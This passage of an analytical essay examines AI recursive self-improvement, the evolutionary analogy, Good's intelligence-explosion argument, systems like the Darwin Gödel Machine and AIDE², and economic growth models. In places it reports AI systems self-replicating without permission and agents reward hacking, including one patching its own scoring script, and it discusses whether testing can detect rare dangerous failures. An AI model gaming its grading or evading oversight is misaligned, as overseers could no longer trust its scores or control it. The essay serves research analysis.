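Boudry seems right that open release has not yet created an ecosystem like Tierra, since a downloaded model does nothing until a person decides to run it. But his answer is more useful for assigning blame than for showing that anyone controls the overall result. When thousands of people each choose for their own reasons, they can produce a result that none of them chose and no one can reverse. Boudry and Friederich mention that Darwin put "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and natural selection, and openly released models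 probably belong there. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will find it hard to use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

The two sides also disagree about whether selecting AI systems for intelligence weakens human control. Müller and colleagues say that farmers selected for traits such as milk and sugar content, which didn't affect their control, while AI companies select for the ability that keeps people in charge of other species. Boudry replies that chess programs far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. That example is weak because a chess program is good only at chess. Companies now select for general skill at planning and using computers, which would also help a system get around restrictions.

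A better point for Boudry is that breeders can select for obedience as well as ability, if they can tell which animals are obedient. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, doubt that developers can tell which AI systems are obedient, because testers see only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and knew nothing about genes. But a dog with a rare fault is a single animal, while an AI model with one can easily be copied many times. If a model fails dangerously in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations would miss the fault about 90% of the time. A million copies each holding one conversation a day would then produce about a hundred such failures daily.

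### What the "Wuhan moment" compares

Müller and colleagues' original paper asked whether AI was approaching a kind of "Wuhan moment" with consequences for the whole world. Boudry objected that natural selection had been making the coronavirus's lineage more infectious for hundreds of millions of years in bats and other animals, whereas people have always controlled the reproduction of AI. Müller and colleagues agreed about the virus but said they had meant something else: scientists had known the possible routes to a new disease before the pandemic, and stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

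Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and notes that many epidemiologists had thought influenza was the more likely threat. But the comparison, as clarified, is about taking precautions before a disaster. It gives no reason to expect AI capability to grow the way infections did, so it doesn't support Shumer's version of the Covid comparison.

### Where current AI falls short of a virus

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that AI already meets the minimal conditions for evolution, because people can copy models, models vary, and people reuse some variants more than others. That is fair, but a virus meets these conditions much more fully.

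Viruses vary because copying their genes introduces random errors. Computers copy a model's weights almost perfectly, so copying produces hardly any variation. New variants appear when developers change the data, the design or the training. Boudry and Friederich observe that most computer viruses likewise spread without evolving.

Inheritance is also less direct in AI than in viruses. When a developer gives an existing model further training, the new version inherits the old one's weights, and with them anything the old one learned. A model that a company trains from scratch inherits only the company's code, data and methods, many of them borrowed from rivals, so its ancestry doesn't form a family tree as a virus's does.

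The largest difference is in selection. The Alpha variant replaced earlier forms of the coronavirus because it passed more easily from person to person, without anyone choosing it. An AI model spreads because a company releases it, customers pay for it or a hobbyist downloads it. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, keeps or discards the rewritten agents largely according to benchmarks that people chose. Tests have shown that some AI systems can copy themselves to other computers without permission, but this falls far short of a population that survives and competes outside the lab.

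If such a population arose, its reproduction number would depend on how many copies each copy set up before somebody deleted it, and the population would stop growing when it ran out of usable computers. Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that governments should ban the release of self-replicating agents, and he expects a long contest between attackers and defenders, like the one over computer viruses. The copies would become more capable only if variants arose and the more capable ones spread better.

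Recursive self-improvement requires none of this. A company could keep every copy of its models on its own chips, decide which ones to run, and still have them design better successors. Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI that chose its successors' features with foresight would be directing its own development as an engineer does, and that natural selection would play little part.

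## The idea of machines that design their successors, and what has been built

The idea that machines could design better machines is decades older than any program able to attempt it. The statistician I. J. Good, who had helped Alan Turing break German codes in the Second World War, was among the first to work it out. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby at many times the cost, and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to advance much faster than ever before from then on, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

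Good also saw two possible obstacles. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, though people could get round this by letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger. There might also be a ceiling on machine intelligence. In that case, computers would translate languages and write uninspired music, but people would still have to make the great discoveries. He thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

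### Good's argument and its missing premise

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most of them date to 1965. The central passage is only a few lines long and contains five steps, the fourth of which Good left unstated:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
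2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine would be a better designer still, and so on. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage, including this condition, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

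The definition in the first step is stricter than the argument requires. A machine that was very bad at poetry and law could still start the process if it was better than people at all the work of designing AI.

If we grant the definition, the first four steps hold. The gap is in the fifth, where each machine is better than the last by an unspecified amount. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the 50th successor is 117 times as capable as the first machine. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine is still better than its designer, as Good said, but capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

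Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also needs the premise that each gain in ability produces at least a proportionate gain in the next design. The philosopher David Chalmers made this premise explicit in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis. In his version of the argument, people build an AI somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and each AI then builds one that exceeds it by at least the same margin. Enough of these steps lead to a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers also showed that the argument works even if intelligence is not a single thing. It needs only some capacity that grows in step with the ability to build systems with more of it, provided that the other abilities people care about tend to rise with it.

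Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities was small compared with the difference in what they designed, since Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person invents nothing of importance. A 10% gain in ability might therefore produce a gain of more than 10% in the next design. The comparison is suggestive, but it involves two people who face the same unsolved problems. Each machine in Good's series would be a better designer than the last but would face harder problems, because its predecessors would already have used the easier ideas.

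Chalmers discussed such obstacles himself. Intelligence might have a limit not far above the human level, people might fall just short of the intelligence needed to start the process, or the returns might diminish. But he thought the main obstacles were more likely to be motivational, since people or machines might decide not to build the next system. Economists now treat the missing premise as a question about the returns to research, which they can try to measure.

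### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, did much to spread the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In 2001 he described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code, so that each rewrite would make it better at the next. In 2008 he debated the idea at length with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many smaller innovations, which competing teams would copy from one another.

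Yudkowsky's seed AI had feedback strong enough for runaway growth, and it needed no human help. Many people who use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" today require only one of these features, or neither. Two METR researchers have sorted the current definitions, which all involve feedback from what models can do to how models improve. For some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, any such feedback counts. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves the phrase for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself, require full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without people.

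By the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement began as soon as a model wrote useful code for an AI company. Favaro and Clark say that, by their own definition, it has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the test is whether a system told to make a better version of itself does so on its own. He put the chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The same article used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that merely helps to speed up AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing. These two uses could leave readers unsure whether Anthropic thought recursive self-improvement had already happened.

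Autonomy also comes in degrees. A system might design its successor without advice but still need people to buy the chips and run the data centre. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore calls recursive self-improvement autonomous when AI systems do much of the work with limited human direction, and asks writers to specify how much people are involved and at which points.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three kinds of system. The first alters its own code without improving, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. The second gets better at a task, but its method of improving stays the same, so its returns diminish. The third gets better at improving itself. Only the third kind could supply Good's missing premise, and according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), no deployed system has convincingly improved in this way.

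The METR researchers avoid the phrase in technical work because of this confusion. They ask instead how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising even if nobody adds researchers or computing power.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Automated research, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion are different things, though people often expect them to arrive together. Automation concerns who does the research. If a company's models did all of its research, but good ideas became harder to find faster than the models improved, capability might grow by 100% in the first year, 80% in the second and 64% in the third. The company's AI would pass Clark's test even though its progress was slowing.

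At a second company, people still choose every experiment, but AI carries them out so well that growth rises from 100% a year to 120% and then 144%, with the same staff and chips. Progress there is accelerating without full automation.

An explosion requires acceleration, but acceleration can be too slow or too brief to cause one. If annual growth rose by two percentage points a year, from 100% to 102% to 104%, it would take 50 years to reach 200%. A faster acceleration might soon stop for lack of data or computing power. The METR researchers do not think the evidence for any such limit is overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

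Anthropic's essay describes separate futures for partial and full automation. In the first, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to this future. In the second, AI systems build their successors, but the supply of computing power and the rate at which the systems found more efficient methods would still limit how fast AI could progress.

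*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI might get better at AI research, or just at the benchmarks for it, without getting better at most other valuable work. Such narrow acceleration would not be the explosion Good had in mind, since his machine surpasses people at everything.

### A compiler, and a machine that waits for proof

An improvement loop can be described by what it changes, what judges the changes and what stays fixed. One of the simplest examples is an optimising compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a chip and rearranges them to run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so it can compile itself. Suppose this makes it 30% faster. If the faster compiler compiles its own source code again, it finishes sooner but produces exactly the same instructions, because it applies the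 same rules. It is faster but no better at optimising, so the second gain is zero. The rules stay fixed throughout, and the compiler's programmers judged them beforehand, when they satisfied themselves that each one preserves the meaning of a program.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite almost any part of its own software, including its own rules. While one part works on a task, another searches for proofs about the whole program, including the part that does the searching. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, its goal and the available information about the world. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite would serve its goal better, on average, than leaving the code alone and searching further.

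Nobody has measured a gain from the Gödel machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build such a system until agents based on language models arrived, and later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced proof with testing. Proof is the strictest standard for a program, but it is almost always unattainable for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. A tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another, even if adding it sounds like an obvious improvement, and in practice nobody can prove beforehand whether it will help.

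### Systems that improve something other than themselves

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program that people supply. People also supply an automatic evaluator that runs and scores each new version. A database stores the versions, and the models base their next proposals on the promising ones. The loop changes only the program, not the evaluator or the Gemini models.

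One of these programs was a kernel (a small, heavily used routine) that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel had therefore taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of its own underlying models. This feedback is real but weak, since it would take about 69 successive 1% reductions to halve the training time.

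The time AlphaEvolve saves people may matter more. Google DeepMind said that the system cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by the following year the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. It had also found better rules for managing a memory cache in two days, which had previously taken people months.

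In March 2026, Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, built a simpler loop called autoresearch (Karpathy, 2026). He gave a coding agent a small but working setup for training a language model. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves and discards it if not, then starts again. A person writes only the instructions, in plain English. The result is measured by the small model's error in predicting text it has not trained on. That measure, the five-minute limit and the model that powers the agent all stay fixed.

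The agent ran 126 experiments in one night, according to VentureBeat, and reduced the error from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte of text. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which cut the time it took to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that AI companies have used for years to tune models automatically. Karpathy replied, as Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, that the older methods were far weaker, whereas his agent can write any code it likes, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. That is a good answer to the charge that autoresearch is nothing new, but it does not make the process recursive. The agent was tuning a different and much smaller model, as Kahn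 points out, so none of its 20 discoveries made the agent better at finding the next one.

Karpathy introduced the project with a joke set in a future where the agents claim to have reached the 10,205th generation of the code and no human can check. That could happen only if an AI company used the method on the models that power such agents. Karpathy expects all the leading companies to do so and thinks the rest is "just engineering", although their training code is orders of magnitude longer than his 630 lines.

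### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some earlier systems used one AI agent to improve another. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) does not count this as self-improvement, because the agent making the changes never improves. If an agent edits its own code, a gain in its coding ability can also help it make the next edit.

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine works in this second way. It began with one simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature for itself and writes it into its code. The system then tests the new version on coding benchmarks. It archives every version that can still edit code, including weak ones, because these sometimes have excellent descendants. The language model and the rules for choosing which agents produce the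 next versions stay fixed.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit specific lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The improvements also helped a newer model. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

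Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears on Good's argument. In a second version of the experiment, the original agent made all the changes, however good its descendants became. The scores rose at first but soon tailed off, while in the main experiment they kept rising. The improved agents had evidently found changes that the original could not, so an agent that was better at coding was also better at improving agents, at least on this small scale. The comparison cannot show whether the gains were proportionate, because a benchmark score stops at 100% and better code around a fixed language model can raise it only so far. One run took about two weeks, and the best agent still fell short of the leading commercial ones.

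Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to agents that do AI research. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness, the code around the language model that selects what to try next and what information to keep. The new version replaces the old one only if its solutions score higher on data withheld from the research agent. The tasks and the language models in both loops stay fixed.

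Over eight days, with nobody intervening, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven passed, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's engineers had spent two years developing an agent that scored 0.749. In two further runs, two and four rewrites passed.

The original agent always built on its best attempt so far and put its entire history into each request to the language model. The final agent switches among five strategies and reads short summaries instead, which made its requests 7 to 50 times shorter on the four outside benchmarks. It matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject that none of the selection tasks had covered. An earlier version did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

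A loop that selects agents for high scores might favor reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes it as a central failure of systems that improve code in a loop. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it on a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. They asked agents to speed up kernels, then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the gain survived. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the engineers' agent.

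The test covered only 38 cases, so the fall was from about 21 cases to 12, and the lead over the engineers' agent was about three cases. The result is encouraging, although nobody knows which rewrites caused it. In one rewrite, the agent patched a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test failed. The repair was legitimate, but part of the rise in the grade may have come from it, and an agent that can patch its own grading could also do so to inflate its score.

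Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But in the eight-day run, the engineers' agent did all the editing, so the rewrites never improved the editor. Srikanth and colleagues hypothesized that returns can accelerate only if an improved agent drives the loop better than the agent that produced it, so they ran a separate "ignition test". The version from step 47 did the editing in three runs of 50 steps, and the engineers' agent did it in three more from the same starting point. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent as editor and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The runs edited by the improved agent came close to their final level in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but results varied so much between runs that they called the test inconclusive, and more runs would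 have cost too much.

### How the systems measure up to the definitions

| System | Does its output help to make the next version? | Do gains make later gains easier? | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising compiler | Yes, once | No | Every optimisation rule |
| Gödel machine | Yes, in the design | Unknown | The axioms and the goal |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, through later Gemini models | Not measured | The problems and the evaluators |
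| Autoresearch | Only if AI companies use its methods on their own models | Not measured | The instructions and the measure of error |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Some evidence | The language model, benchmarks and selection rules |
| AIDE² | Only in the ignition test | Inconclusive | The language models, tasks and grading |

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine meet the definition of recursive self-improvement that accepts any feedback. A compiler would also meet it if compilers counted as AI, which suggests the definition is too loose to help us predict much about the future. No system in the table has shown super-exponential growth.

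None is fully autonomous either, because in every case people decided what "better" means. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, likewise found that nearly all of them study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed external judge. In open-ended self-improvement, the system would also change the standard by which it judges improvements. The survey found that self-improvement works best where the judge is most reliable, and it ranks formal proof checkers highest and a model's unaided opinion of its own work lowest.

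Clark's test is hard because an AI told to make a better version of itself gets no benchmark with the instruction. Yang, a researcher, told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still choose which part of the code AI should improve, and that AI cannot yet judge its own results well enough. If an AI cannot tell good work from bad, the loop may stop after one round. Karpathy, who is more optimistic, says a swarm of agents can improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient substitute, such as the performance of a smaller model. The disagreement is partly about how much of AI research can be reduced to such measures.

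### Drexler's picture, in which no single self improves

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that people should look for recursive improvement in a process spread over many specialised tools and the people who use them, not in a self-improving machine. Researchers once had to work out by hand the derivatives used to adjust a neural network's weights. Software such as Theano automated this, and many more people could take up deep learning. Theano sped up the research that led to better tools, though it did not improve itself.

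Drexler sees the same thing happening now across AI research, in writing code, preparing data, tuning models and tracking experiments. Many of the tools are AI systems that benefit from the research they speed up. Removing one bottleneck brings a small gain, but removing all of them would be revolutionary. AI can also coordinate the tools, so together they could become general even if no single tool does.

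This describes AlphaEvolve better than the idea of a seed AI does. A faster kernel makes Gemini cheaper to train, and a later Gemini model can power a better AlphaEvolve, but engineers have to choose the problems and put the results to use. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, Good was also describing feedback in the development of technology, which need not involve a single program that rewrites its own code. In his 1962 essay, a self-improving machine was only a way around the problem of a machine too selfish to design its replacement.

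But Drexler's picture does not supply the missing premise. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, yet sustaining Moore's law still took constant outside effort. Thousands of AI tools may or may not produce much stronger feedback. Weco's test of one agent against its predecessor cannot settle this if the improvement is spread across a whole company.

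## When improvement becomes self-sustaining

Good's argument is missing the premise that gains in ability bring at least proportionate gains in design. An equation from economics turns this premise into a comparison of two numbers. The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research drives growth, and several groups have since applied it to AI.

### Jones's equation

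In Jones's model, the growth of a technology depends on how much effort people put into improving it and on how much they have already found. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation equivalent to

*g* = θ × *E*^λ / *A*^β.

*A* is the level of the technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and *g* is the rate at which *A* grows. *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

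The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is normally below 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

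Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, a rise of 52%, while doubling the level of the technology divides it by 2^0.5, a fall of 29%. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore falls as the technology improves, and it stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

The two effects cancel when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. The technology then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*. In the example it is 1.2, so if the number of researchers rises by 10% a year, efficiency rises by 12% a year. With steady growth, cumulative effort also rises by 10% a year, so *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

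Up to this point the equation describes AI progress as the sceptics see it, with all the effort coming from outside.

### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the company's stock of computing power, *K*, stays fixed. Research effort then depends on how many copies the chips can run, so it is *K* × *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

*g* = θ × *K*^λ × *A*^(λ − β).

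The growth rate now rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology improves.

When efficiency doubles, so does the research workforce, which raises the growth rate by 52% if λ is 0.6. The remaining ideas also become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by 29% if β is 0.5. The combined effect is to multiply the growth rate by 1.52 × 0.71, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes 0.93 years and the third 0.87. These times form a geometric series whose sum is 1 / (1 − 0.933), or about 15 years. Under this equation, infinitely many doublings would occur within that time.

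If λ is 0.4 instead, *r* is 0.8. Doubling the workforce then raises the growth rate by only 32%, too little to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The table shows how many years different numbers of doublings take if the first takes one year.

| Doublings completed | Years at *r* = 0.8 | Years at *r* = 1 | Years at *r* = 1.2 |
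|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 41.8 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 30 | 97.5 | 30 | 13.1 |
| 40 | 209 | 40 | 14.0 |

After three doublings, the slowest case is only about five months behind the fastest, even though progress is slowing in the first and heading for infinity in the second. So *r* matters a great deal over decades, but it would be hard to tell from the first few years of data whether it was above or below 1.

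How quickly growth speeds up depends on β as well as *r*. In Tadepalli's version of the result, a 1% rise in *A* changes the growth rate by β(*r* − 1)%. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.25, *r* would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take only 3.4% less time than the last, and all the doublings together would take 29 times as long as the first, instead of 15 times.

### Why the sum never reaches infinity

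Nobody working on these models seems to expect efficiency to become infinite. Jones's equation must stop holding by the date at which it predicts this, perhaps because algorithms reach a limit to how efficient they can get. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that even without such a limit, the equation has a problem because it lets each improvement help with the next one immediately. In reality an improvement helps only once it is part of a model or a tool, and Ord calls this delay the generation time, by analogy with the spread of disease.

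If there is a minimum generation time, however short, growth can accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any date, because only finitely many rounds fit into a given period and each adds a finite amount. If improvements in the example with *r* at 1.2 feed back only every six months, efficiency grows by about a third in the first six months. After 15 years, when the continuous version reaches infinity, efficiency has risen about two million-fold and is more than doubling every six months. Growth is still super-exponential, and the condition for it is still that *r* exceeds 1.

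For growth to reach infinity, the rounds of improvement would have to get shorter and shorter, for example a year, then six months, then three. Ord doubts that they could shrink towards zero, because the quick rounds, such as an agent rewriting the code around itself in seconds, cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, settle into a very fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

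### When AI does only part of the research

The derivation also assumed that AI does all the research, and that research consists only of thinking. Epoch AI warns that if experiments matter too, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources they need, the simple condition makes runaway growth look easier to reach than it is.

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which also applies when people still do some of the research. They add up two effects that a 1% rise in efficiency has on the number of improvements found per year. The direct effect is 1 − β per cent, because existing methods help researchers but also leave harder ideas to find. The indirect effect comes from AI, because more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find more improvements. Its size is the product of the elasticities of these two steps. Growth in efficiency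 accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1%.

With β at 0.5, the direct effect is 0.5%. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability produces 0.5% more improvements. The indirect effect is then 0.4%, so the total is 0.9% and growth slows. If models become better at research, so that a 1% rise in capability produces 0.7% more improvements, the total is 1.06% and growth accelerates. People could still be doing some of the work. The acceleration could also stop later if the elasticities fell again, for example because experiments became the bottleneck.

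Tadepalli objects instead to the simple model's treatment of research effort as a single quantity. If only the total mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much work a chip does on tasks AI can perform, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can perform.

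The tasks complement one another, so the ones that only people can do limit total research output. With the degree of complementarity that Tadepalli uses, an AI that can do half the tasks could raise output to at most about six times what the human staff would produce alone, even with unlimited computing power. For an AI that can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times. Greater capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed stock of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. Computing power and capability each have their own version of *r*, and the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates.

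In this model, AI never does quite all of the research. Progress accelerates only if the share left to people shrinks fast enough, which is a weaker condition than the full automation that Forethought assumes. But that share must keep shrinking, so if AI could never learn the last 5% of tasks, the acceleration would eventually end.

### Burtsev's recursive reproduction number

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences applies the reproduction number from epidemiology to gains in AI research ability. This is the closest formal counterpart to the epidemic comparison. If a company discovers a useful training trick a month earlier than it otherwise would have, its models are slightly better for a while, and they help with the next round of research. The small lead grows over successive development cycles if the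 reproduction number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Burtsev measures research capability, *x*, by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps in *x* stand for equal percentage cuts in cost. On his scale today's AI is at 0, and the limit of the present research paradigm is at 1. The speed of progress is

d*x*/d*t* = *b* × *f*(*x*) × e^Φ,

where *b* is a baseline set by outside effort, *f*(*x*) shrinks towards zero as the limit approaches, and e^Φ is the factor by which AI speeds up the research. Four quantities determine how the feedback behaves:

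- The recursive gain, *a*, is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity. If *a* is 3, a step of 0.01 in *x* could raise it by about 3%.
- The operational closure, χ, is the share of that gain that survives the development pipeline. Some AI-written ideas fail their tests, wait months for a reviewer or never get into the next model.
- The hardening of the frontier, σ, is how quickly research gets more difficult. If σ is 2, the same step of 0.01 makes further progress about 2% slower.
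- The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement comes back as greater research productivity.

The recursive reproduction number compares the gain that gets through with the growing difficulty:

R_AI = χ*a* / σ.

A laboratory can have high closure even with many human reviewers, if they quickly put good AI contributions to use. Full automation does not guarantee high closure, since an automatic system whose output keeps failing its tests has low closure.

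Jones's equation is a special case of Burtsev's model. If AI does all the research and *x* is the logarithm of efficiency, then the gain that gets through is λ, the hardening is β, and the recursive reproduction number is λ/β, which is *r*. Both approaches therefore have the same threshold. Burtsev adds a delay and lets the feedback strengthen or weaken as AI improves.

The baseline *b* does not appear in the formula for R_AI, so in the basic version of the model, a government that doubled research spending would speed up progress without changing R_AI. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether R_AI has passed 1.

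### A weak scenario that crosses the line

In Burtsev's scenarios, closure starts at 50% and rises towards 100% as AI improves, following the curve χ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10*x*)). Hardening is 2 / (1 − *x*), so it starts at 2 and grows without limit as AI approaches the frontier. In the scenario he calls weakly supercritical, *a* is 3. The table shows the balance at several levels of capability.

| *x* | Closure | Productivity gained from a 0.01 step | Productivity lost to hardening | R_AI |
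|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | nearly 100% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 0.30 |

The number starts at 0.75 and rises with ability because more of AI's work gets through the pipeline. It passes the threshold of 1 at about *x* = 0.11, peaks near 1.06, and falls back below 1 at about *x* = 0.30 as hardening outweighs this gain.

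An observer would barely notice this happening. Leaving aside the delay, the speed of progress stays within 3% of its starting value up to *x* = 0.4, and it rises by less than 2% while the number is above 1. Because *x* is a logarithm, this nearly constant speed looks like ordinary exponential growth. But without feedback, progress at *x* = 0.4 would have slowed to 36% of its starting speed.

Burtsev runs the model with four values of *a* and compares the results with a baseline that has no feedback. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, at *x* = 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs far better on the same tasks, at 0.8. Times are in years from 2026.

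| Scenario | *a* | R_AI at the start | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

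Feedback shortens the second stretch much more than the first, because its effect accumulates while research without it slows down. Feedback can matter even when R_AI is below the threshold of 1. In the smooth scaling scenario, R_AI stays far below 1, yet ASI arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback.

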